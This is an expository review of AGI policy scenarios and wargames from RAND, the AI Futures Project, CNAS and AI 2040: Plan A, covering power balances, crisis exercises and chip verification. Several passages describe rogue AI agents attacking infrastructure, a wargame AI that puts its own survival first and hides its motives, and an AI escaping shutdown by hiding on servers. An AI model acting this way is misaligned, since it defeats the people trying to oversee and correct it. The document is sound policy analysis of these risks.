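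Pavel and colleagues argue that what leaders believe about AGI may matter more than what it can do. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Jack Clark of Anthropic discussed RAND's later work on preventive attack and raised a question that is also awkward for their project, which is whether telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might make war more likely. Clark did not think "inform people" was a complete answer. Still, officials who first learned about AGI in the middle of a crisis might be more dangerous than those who had thought about it for years.

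### What the design settles in advance

Without dates, it is hard to tell how much a lead matters. In The New '90s, other countries develop AGI more than a year after the United States. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, so a one-year lead would probably be decisive. If AI improved slowly, the same lead might be little more than a commercial advantage.

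Another problem is that the futures have no probabilities, so an official who can prepare for only two or three of them gets no help in picking the most likely. The team deliberately put impact before likelihood, using a RAND approach to decisions under deep uncertainty, where nobody has odds that everyone can trust.

Every RAND future also assumes that AGI is possible and would transform the world. Jake Sullivan, a former U.S. national security adviser, and Tal Feldman do not assume this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay republished by Kritik Bakis. Their eight worlds come from three questions: whether AI progresses to superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. In four of those worlds, AI progress plateaus for an extended period, a possibility RAND's table leaves out. RAND's design also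 fixes who gains in each future, while Sullivan and Feldman leave this open because they want to work out which policies would help.

This undercuts one of RAND's main conclusions, that the degree of centralization is "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development. The conclusion may be right, but the table is no evidence for it. Pavel and colleagues made centralization an axis because the interviewees kept bringing it up, and every kind of outcome appears in both rows. Other assumptions determine the outcome. For example, cost separates Cold War 2 from The Wild Frontier, and The Corked Bottle requires an early accident.

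Defining the columns by national power also has a drawback. The AGI Coup shares a column with The Wild Frontier because the United States and its adversaries lose power in both. This grouping is sensible for studying the balance of power, but it puts a world ruled by AI systems beside one in which people are still in charge of a great many quarreling organizations.

The team admits that its axes are not independent. Export controls, which are a product of geopolitics, can reduce the number of countries able to build AGI, while cheaper training makes it harder for any one country to dominate. The team also says that the set is not exhaustive and that its assumptions could be wrong. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, whereas labor economists might have built the table around jobs instead of states. The futures may therefore overemphasize technical factors and leave out whatever the AI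 experts overlooked.

Pavel and colleagues draw some lessons for policymakers but avoid detailed recommendations. They favor keeping the US lead in research and talent and building alliances around shared principles for governing AGI, mainly because these help in the futures where American interests do well. They think strong safety and alignment protocols may be necessary however the balance of power shifts.

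## Crisis exercises at RAND and the AI Futures Project

RAND's eight futures only describe where AGI might lead. In the "Day After AGI" exercises, other RAND researchers place participants in a simulated AI crisis and ask them what the president should do. The AI Futures Project runs a longer game in which one player takes the role of the AI.

### How a Day After exercise works

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so uncertain, that American policy will probably develop through crises rather than mainly in advance. To help officials prepare for a crisis, RAND's exercises collect the questions players need answered and the capabilities and prewritten plans, or "playbooks", they wish they had.

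The standard version simulates the National Security Council's Principals Committee, in which cabinet secretaries and other senior officials agree on advice for the president. It has 10 to 16 players. An expert briefs them on intelligence reports and public information, they ask questions, and they discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drafted. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or moves in an unexpected direction, and the players advise the president again. The facilitator then asks how their first advice looks in hindsight. Some groups also work backward to find what could have prevented the crisis. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups.

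The game is set 12 to 18 months after the day of play. Players assume that technology, politics and foreign relations are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them. RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the committee's first recommendation doesn't change what happens in the second turn, and players never find out whether their plan would have worked.

By October 2025 the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven, who describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises took more than 1,400 player hours, with about 13 people in each.

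### Two Moonshots

The first scenario RAND wrote up was Two Moonshots, which it ran six times. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company calls AGI.

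Predd and colleagues report that players had to judge whether the technical claims behind both announcements were true. One reason for doubt is that the company wants money. Players also argued about what was holding American companies back. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to share government data, including classified data.

Players disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

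Advice also depended on how much time players thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Suppose one player thinks the company means that its system can do most office work. Firms and ministries would need years to adopt it, leaving time to order tests and consult Congress. Another player thinks the company means a system that can build its own successor, so a delay of a few months might permanently decide who leads. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored aggressive action, fast enough that the government would have to cut short its usual procedures.

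The loose definition of AGI, which makes forecasts hard to compare, could also change what advisers tell a president in an emergency. Advisers' policy views may also shape which definition they choose, since someone who already wants to stay ahead of China has a reason to prefer one that makes speed essential. Six discussions are too few to separate the two effects.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND built its next published scenario around loss of control. Smith and colleagues concede that it is unclear how such a risk would appear, but they judged its potential size enough to justify an exercise. RAND ran the scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted the rest of the country. Nobody knows who did it. A week later, the committee learns that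 autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

Players gave different advice depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while seeking its close cooperation, so players in every run asked for faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers and protecting military communications.

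In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any such crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications networks needed to organize a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

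On the first turn, players in every run questioned whether the government could shut down connected machines on a large scale. Officials could start checking this now with the companies that make and operate those machines. Many players also thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI, but this is less informative because RAND had written a scenario in which the AI was already almost everywhere.

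### Other crises and other players

RAND has since extended the series with ten exercises involving 119 participants, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players' advice depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

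*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) also describes sessions in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake. Officials also have no independent way to test the model and must rely on what the developer chooses to tell them. Then a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, and because anyone can download the weights, the government loses the leverage it had in the first turn.

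In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used five other RAND exercises, interviews and published research to examine what business and civil society could do if governments moved too slowly. They want AI developers and cloud providers to maintain separate risk teams with formal ways to pass warnings upward. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. Employers, unions and charities could plan for job losses and help communities cope with them.

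A larger set of 26 games, which RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026, covered an economic crisis and the role of business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports that players in nearly every game expected AGI to be able to displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. It concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has. The games offer limited support for that conclusion because they assume profound economic disruption from the start. But the worry about safety nets is plausible. American unemployment insurance, for example, typically lasts no more than about six months, which is little help to someone whose occupation has disappeared.

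### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times, with eight to 14 players in each game. The games informed both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Play begins in April 2027, when the United States and China both already have a superhuman coder. The project thinks that major governments are unlikely to intervene before an AI can do the work of a research engineer, but that they will consider extreme measures after April 2027.

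In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game he took part in with about a dozen people around a conference table. The players acting as the US president and his chief of staff sat across from Adler, and a man beside him represented the entire AI-safety community. Other players in these games represent China, Europe and the leading AI companies. Players pursue their characters' goals, drawing on what they know about AI or national security, while someone from the AI Futures Project guides the game. Each 30-minute round represents a few months, during which AI improves at the pace described in *AI 2027*.

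Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which came out misaligned. The AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. It also became more capable every round, including at training better AI systems. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably have thought of better plans than his.

Most games end with the development of superintelligence. Sometimes the governments pay too little attention and let the leading company take power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

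Some of these results follow from the rules. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about eight months after the game's starting point. At a few months per round, players reach it in three or four rounds, about halfway through a four-hour session, unless someone stops it. The mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs comes at least partly from the dice. The wars are more interesting because they depend on players' choices, although choosing war is much easier in a game than in reality.

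### Who gets a seat

| | RAND's Day After exercises | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours, in two turns | Four hours, in 30-minute rounds |
| Main seats | The Principals Committee, or a European cabinet | Governments, AI companies, the safety community and the AI |
| Starting point | 12 to 18 months after the day of play | April 2027 in *AI 2027* |
| Source of information | An expert's briefing on a prepared crisis | The facilitator and the other players |
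| Role of the AI | Part of the crisis | A player |

Everyone on RAND's committee works for the same president. The players can disagree about China, but nobody represents China or can turn down an American offer. The company in Two Moonshots also appears only in the briefing, so there is no chief executive to question. This suits RAND's aim of learning what a group of advisers would need to know. The AI Futures Project's game is better for studying bargaining, because the other side can refuse, lie or do something the organizers hadn't thought of.

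The difference matters most for the AI. Robot Insurgency's players wanted to understand the rogue agents' psychology and communicate with them, but they made little progress because RAND had written agents that stayed silent and had no known motives. Adler's AI had motives, and the person playing it had reason to hide them. A RAND committee can practice responding to an AI that has obviously gone wrong, but practicing how to notice that a helpful AI is misleading its users probably requires somebody to play the AI.

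### Small groups and invented crises

The participant counts for Robot Insurgency add up to 50: seven current or former government principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND or elsewhere, 15 of them junior. In one run, junior analysts filled nine of the 12 seats. The findings are therefore weak evidence of what senior officials would do, even though some very senior people took part.

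RAND also chose its players, starting with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added agencies with national-security responsibilities that AGI might affect, and finally invited people who were recommended or had shown an interest in AI. People who think AGI is hype are less likely to end up in such a group. RAND wanted a range of experience more than a representative sample, and Smith and colleagues plan to wait for many more runs of each scenario before judging which policies are best.

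Lists of missing capabilities are more reliable findings than counts of opinions. If one experienced group can't say how to shut down infected machines, that is enough reason to find out whether anyone can. RAND may also run Robot Insurgency again with some of the capabilities players asked for, such as rapid attribution. If players in that version know from the start that an AI is responsible and still can't agree on working with China, attribution was not the main obstacle.

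Intelligence Rising, a separate game about AI races, has produced similar lessons. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It emphasizes that races are destabilizing, that international cooperation is crucial and that corporate and national interests are hard to reconcile. The overlap with RAND's findings is some evidence about how informed people reason about AI, but weaker evidence about how governments would behave, because players have agreed to take the danger seriously during the game.

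No game can establish what a superintelligence could do. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a participant's account of an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*. The AI openly went rogue, and the players had servers unplugged around the world. They took a few months to lock everything down, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost, because they expected the AI to find some way back that they couldn't foresee. Adler worried that a human player makes the AI too weak, but players who correct for this by assuming it has plans nobody can describe may overestimate it.

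## CNAS's Superpowers and AGI, on turning capability into national power

Most of the AI Futures Project's games end when someone develops superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* places the arrival of AGI nearer the beginning, because a government that has AGI must still do something useful with it. The author, according to CNAS's newsletter *Sharper* (2026), is Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who now works on Indo-Pacific security at the think tank. Stokes assumes AGI and uses what CNAS calls "informed speculation", based on the history of American–Chinese rivalry, to ask who would gain power from it.

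### Why AGI might not bring dominance

CNAS mainly argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would still have to use it to gain wealth, power and influence. For that, the AI would need to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply or effectively than the alternatives. CNAS thinks this could sometimes prove unworkable.

Suppose an AI can do a naval logistics officer's job, but the computing costs $400,000 a year and an officer costs $150,000. The navy has little reason to use it except where officers are scarce. If the price falls to $15,000, cost is no longer a problem, but the navy still has to give the AI access to classified records and decide who answers for its mistakes. Better planning might also get more out of the navy's existing ships, but it won't replace the ones in dry dock.

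Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* takes the opposing view, that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The two claims are partly about different things, since CNAS is writing about AGI, not superintelligence. Someone could believe that governments would benefit slowly from AGI and quickly from superintelligence. The disagreement would then be mostly about how soon AGI leads to superintelligence.

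CNAS also reposted a commentary from The Dispatch that describes a faster scenario. In *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an AGI modifies its own algorithms and becomes superintelligent, possibly before anyone notices. Such a system could give its designer enormous power or escape human control. Some defense writers also expect AI capability to turn into national power quickly. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson expects AI to exceed human abilities within about a decade and bring "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought and war. Segal takes a middle position in *The AI Balance of Power*. He thinks superintelligence would transform the whole strategic landscape, but doesn't assume it will arrive.

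### How far China is pursuing AGI

*AI 2027* has China's leader merge the country's AI research into one national effort. CNAS is less sure that China is racing to build AGI. It considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

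Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds Chinese developers competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what Beijing wants. American export controls, for example, have limited their computing power. CNAS's Ruby Scanlon says the Chinese government has been "really pushing this diffusion agenda".

If turning AI capability into national power is the hard part, this emphasis might be a strength. A country whose factories, hospitals and ministries already use slightly worse AI could gain more than a country that has the best model but few organizations ready to use it. China could then gain ground in national power even while trailing in AI research. This would be less plausible if the best model could soon design a much better one.

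Washington's view of China's goals also matters. If American officials mistake a Chinese program to spread useful AI for a sprint to AGI, they may take risks to win a race that China has not entered. They could also miss a real push for AGI, since China's priorities are changing and the same chips and engineers can often serve either goal.

### Five ways AGI could shift power

CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power. It sets limits on them to bring some realism to a debate that it thinks "often veers into the fantastical". Its general test is whether a state can put AGI to valuable use at a reasonable cost, and this test applies differently to each mechanism.

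The first mechanism is faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. How much this matters depends on the growth rate and on how long the lead lasts. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 3 percent a year without AGI while the other grows at 10 percent with it, the second is only about 7 percent larger after one year and needs more than ten years to become twice as large. If AGI raised growth to 30 percent, it would be twice as large in about three years. A one-year head start therefore gives a fairly small advantage unless growth is extraordinary or the leader can stop its rival from catching up.

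A separate RAND report describes how an early lead might become permanent. It defines a "decisive economic advantage" as one in which AI capabilities, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another, so that the gap keeps widening. This is a stronger claim about growth than CNAS makes, but it includes CNAS's condition, because a country that built AGI and failed to deploy it would have no extra income to reinvest, so the loop would not start.

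The second mechanism is consolidated influence over the global information environment. If billions of people got their news and advice from one country's AI systems, that country could affect what they believed. But people have to choose those systems, and the most capable one may not be the most popular. In *Sharper*, CNAS's Vivek Chilukuri writes that people worldwide are increasingly using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, as free and customizable alternatives to American ones. Customization also limits the developer's influence, because a user such as a ministry in Jakarta can retrain the model to give different answers.

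New military capabilities are the third mechanism. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to give its owner military advantages but doubts that they would leave an enemy defenseless, partly because of physical limits. Software that finds targets twice as fast is of limited use to an army running out of missiles, and an opponent can disperse its forces, disconnect important networks or threaten nuclear retaliation. Commanders also need to know that a system will do what they intend, a problem CNAS takes up separately in *Off Target* (2026).

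The fourth mechanism, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, differs from the others because the country that builds the AI may be the first one harmed. Analyzing the balance of power works well when the damage stays within one country. If an American system wrecked the American power grid and went no further, for example, China would gain in relative terms. But the analysis works poorly if a system escapes human control worldwide, because it would then hardly matter which country had been ahead.

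CNAS calls the fifth mechanism "downstream political effects". It wants programs to cushion AGI's impact on society, so that social cohesion does not deteriorate at home or abroad. This mechanism can work against the first one. The faster companies turn AGI into output, the faster they may put people out of work, and a government facing mass unemployment may have little attention left for competing with China. A country that adopted AGI more slowly could come out ahead politically even if its economy fell behind. But a faster adopter could spend some of its new wealth on those programs, if its politics allowed it.

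### Choices in the four phases

CNAS also divides the emergence of AGI into four phases. In the first, the United States and China are both pursuing it. CNAS's advice to Washington includes balancing near-term and long-term bets on AI, which makes sense if AGI may come late or be hard to use. It also wants to keep American resources and technology from helping China's AI development, but recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. The prospects for these channels improved in May 2026, when the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up further talks. CNAS expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in tension, and thinks policymakers will have to manage them together.

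In the second phase, one country is about to reach AGI and the other must decide whether to try to stop it. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against China. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes some of the options for the "laggard state", which could sabotage its rival's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, or bomb the data centers with conventional weapons. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*.

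The discussion of bombing attracted most of the attention. In *鲁莽至极* ("Reckless in the Extreme", 2026), the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) objected to treating a hypothetical technology as grounds for attacking civilian infrastructure. Stokes wants officials to study the feasibility and risks of strikes, which is different from recommending them. But Chinese officials cannot know whether the study will lead to strikes, and they might respond by dispersing or burying their data centers, or by threatening American ones.

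The case for a strike is also in tension with CNAS's central claim that AGI does not automatically bring dominance. If that claim is right, the United States has less reason to risk war with a nuclear power to keep China from getting AGI first. It could let China have AGI and compete over what each country does with it. The best reply is that "not automatically" still leaves a chance of dominance, and that waiting to see whether China succeeds might mean acting when it is too strong to stop. So the case for a strike depends on how likely China is to turn AGI into power quickly. An exercise that assumes a Chinese AGI would be overwhelming leaves out this question, which is the most important one.

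In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage makes an all-out race so risky. They borrow an idea from the Cold War, when each superpower tried to make sure its nuclear forces could survive an attack. They want a more resilient AI ecosystem, so that an attack would set a country back less and be less tempting to launch.

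In the third phase, one country has AGI and the other does not. If China gets there first, CNAS wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer the technology or steal it, whereas in *AI 2027* China steals from the United States. Stokes thinks China's record of taking American intellectual property justifies American theft, but he notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to collect technological secrets. Theft alone would also not be enough, because by CNAS's own argument, a country with stolen weights would still need the chips to run them and organizations able to use them.

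By the fourth phase both countries have AGI, much as in RAND's Cold War 2, so more depends on how well each one uses it and whose systems other countries adopt. CNAS's recommendations to counter authoritarian digital infrastructure and to offer AI compatible with democracy fit this phase well, although Washington would have to start on them earlier. CNAS adds that the American alternatives should not unnecessarily constrain other countries' sovereign choices. A government that has just escaped dependence on Beijing may not want to depend on Washington instead.

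### If nobody can tell when AGI arrives

The phases are useful only if governments know which one they are in. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if the emergence of AGI is "neither discrete nor observable". The emergence would be gradual if AI improved one skill at a time, with no particular day on which it became general. Outsiders might miss it if a company or government kept its best system secret, or if the system's capabilities were hard to judge. Segal points out that it is mainly the companies building new models that understand their strengths and weaknesses. Washington might therefore struggle to assess an American system, let alone a Chinese one.

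CNAS proposes tracking the inputs to AGI, along with important performance thresholds. Inputs such as chips are easier to count than ideas, but they don't reveal what a training run has produced. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that China is on the cusp of AGI, and that an intelligence indicator would detect this 90 percent of the time if it were true but give a false alarm 10 percent of the time if it weren't. When the alarm sounds, the chance that China is on the cusp is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 percent, so roughly two alarms in three would be false. That might be good enough for calling Beijing or tightening security, but it is far too unreliable to justify bombing a data center.

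### What quick conversion would require

For AGI to bring dominance quickly, several things would have to be true. Running many copies would have to be cheap. The AI would need to gain power mainly through software and existing equipment, or get factories and robots built very fast. Officials and executives would have to let it act without lengthy approval. All this would have to happen before the rival caught up or interfered.

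*AI 2027* meets most of these conditions but not the last. OpenBrain has a two-month lead, but building up robot production takes about a year, and by then China has robot factories too. So even in a scenario with an extremely fast takeoff, the United States does not turn its AI lead into dominance over China, and the AI systems end up with the power instead.

They do so partly by taking over the work of conversion, from advising officials to getting the factories built. In CNAS's central claim, the state applies AGI instead, and CNAS classes an AI acting for itself as misalignment or loss of control. None of the five mechanisms is an obedient AI that does the converting for its government, for example by reorganizing a ministry or working out how to retool a shipyard. Such an AI would weaken the argument considerably, because slow and inexperienced organizations are a large part of what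 makes conversion hard, though construction and legislation would still take time.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small lead in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. He then asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. In an essay announced on the site that hosts Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*, Anthony Aguirre answers that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it".

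Aguirre's conclusion doesn't follow from speed alone, since a fast and capable AI might also be loyal. But a government in a hurry would have to let the AI make more decisions with less checking, which would make disloyalty harder to notice. Loss of control is therefore more closely tied to the growth and military mechanisms than listing the five mechanisms separately suggests.

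## AI 2040: Plan A, an arms-control scenario by AI-safety forecasters

Like *AI 2027*, *AI 2040: Plan A* starts from the danger of a race in which AI systems improve AI faster than anyone can check the results. But in this scenario, the United States and China stop the race with a verified deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen led the work with five co-authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the AI Futures Project published it on July 9, 2026.

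*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends the deal but doesn't predict it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario assumes American leaders make only good choices, while everyone else is meant to behave realistically, which includes trying to cheat. The AI Futures Project calls this method "scenario scrutiny". A planner writes out in detail how a policy would succeed and looks for the places where the story stops being believable. This can expose problems in how a deal would work, but it can't show whether an American president would want one, because the scenario assumes so from the start.

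### The choice in 2029

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has five plans to choose from. Kokotajlo went through them in August 2026 on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up its lead over China |
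| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a verified slowdown in which cautious development continues |
| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

In the story, the president proposes Plan A and China accepts. China's leaders share some American worries about disruption and loss of control. They also think they are losing the race, so a guaranteed tie would be an improvement.

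Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may have put events in the wrong order. Almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because this would be easier and would give China something to match.

### Finding and watching the chips

The deal limits the training of new AI models. To enforce it, the two governments track chips, which are much easier to find than ideas. They first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design the most advanced ones and only a few factories make them, so the governments can restrict sales to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Next they locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. Finally, each government moves its country's chips to licensed sites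 that the other can audit.

AI 2040: Plan A estimates that 98.5 percent of existing chips would be found, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, give a similar figure of about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

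Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. *Training* creates or changes a model, while *inference* runs a finished one, for example to answer a customer's question. As Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, AI 2040 proposes first checking that chips are doing only inference, and moving to verified training later.

One way to tell training a model from using it to answer questions is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. If a model consists of a trillion one-byte numbers and each rack of chips can send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update to the model would take about 28 hours, whereas sending the text of an answer takes a fraction of a second. Cheaters could compress their updates or send them less often, so the limit would slow training a great deal without making it impossible.

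Inspectors can also record what goes into and out of the chips, then rerun a random sample to see whether an approved model gives the same results. If they recheck one computation in a thousand, someone who needs 5,000 forbidden computations has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding detection. This method doesn't cover chips the inspectors haven't found. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

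Kokotajlo's rule of thumb gives a rough check on that. He guesses that ten times less computing power makes AI research about three times slower. A project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips would then move about one-seventh as fast as one with all of them. It would go faster if it could copy better algorithms from everyone else, which the deal makes easier.

### Research in public

All new training takes place at sites where inspectors from several countries log and publish the work. Plan A calls this "total research transparency". A METR employee, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes it roughly as letting everyone see whatever an AI company's researchers can see and run any experiment those researchers can run. The plan keeps model weights secret and protects customers' data.

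METR had recently investigated the risk of losing control of companies' AI systems, but it had to show in advance why each question mattered, couldn't ask for a detailed description of how companies train their models, and had to let them redact what they had shared. Under total transparency, outsiders could come across dangers they hadn't known to ask about. However, companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

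The plan is meant to get most of its progress from additional chips instead of better algorithms, because secret projects can also read the published research. From the early 2030s, both governments jointly raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts.

Companies use these systems for alignment research, even though the systems may themselves be misaligned. The main protection is to confine them to data centers they can't escape from, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. In the scenario, researchers have solved it by about 2040.

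Even during this slowdown, the economy would grow faster than in any boom in history. Rodriguez and Cox put growth at about 85 percent in 2032–33, which would double the economy in a little over 13 months, compared with 23 years at 3 percent growth. Governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

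In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long survey of responses, Zvi Mowshowitz judges the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. The inspections probably would, but the political bargain would be harder to keep because there would be less new wealth to compensate people who lost their jobs and countries that accepted limits.

### What keeps each side in the deal

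Under the deal, China gains access to American research and time to catch up. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, puts China's share of the world's computing power at 8 percent before the deal and 20 percent in 2040, while the American share falls from 80 to 35 percent. In return, the United States avoids a race that its own companies might lose control of and a future in which one chief executive or president commands the only superintelligence. Other countries get access to the AIs, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth.

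When the two governments disagree about what is safe, they bargain. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can keep learning while in use, which would be very profitable but would undermine pre-release safety tests. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators disagree. The two presidents shout and threaten each other, and eventually both countries ban it.

A complete breakdown of the deal would be more dangerous than never having had one, because the world would have far more chips. Davidson calculates that computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI research three times faster, as Kokotajlo guessed on Lawfare, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take four or five days in 2040. With Davidson's factor of five, it would take about 14 hours.

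AI 2040: Plan A proposes enforcing the deal between the United States and China through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each country would struggle to defend them from the other. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the rival government. If one country breaks the deal, the other destroys the violator's new data centers and loses its own in return. Both are then left with roughly the computing power they had at the start.

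Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the planned response to cheating. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage a country from punishing a cheater. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, the American advantage in computing power would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1, because China would lose most of what it had gained. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could soon rebuild.

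Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall but leans toward limiting the number of chips at first and letting algorithms improve slowly. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a contested expert judgment.

In The Corked Bottle, RAND's scenario of an AI treaty, inspections are patchy and both great powers cheat. AI 2040 assumes that both would like to cheat and tries to make cheating worse for them than complying. Suppose a government values successful cheating at 4, keeping the deal at 3 and a renewed race at 2. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p* and the race then resumes, cheating has an expected value of 4 − 2*p*, which exceeds 3 only when *p* is below one-half. If a government that is caught also loses its new data centers, lowering the 2 to 1, the threshold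 falls to one-third.

In this example, fairly good inspections would be enough even if the threat of destruction weren't credible. But a government that believed secret superintelligence would let it dominate the world might value successful cheating at 40. Without a credible threat of destruction, inspectors would then need to catch cheating more than 97 percent of the time. Whether the deal holds or ends up like RAND's depends heavily on whether leaders think they could control a superintelligence they built in secret.

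### Tools that don't exist yet

Much of the inspection technology is unfinished. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the forecasters' own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet in the scenario, governments go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for rerunning computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips.

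Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to close data centers and check compliance in other ways, such as with inspectors and satellites. The new technology would allow the data centers to reopen. A treaty is therefore possible without it, but companies would lose their revenue, whereas the technology would add a percent or less to construction costs.

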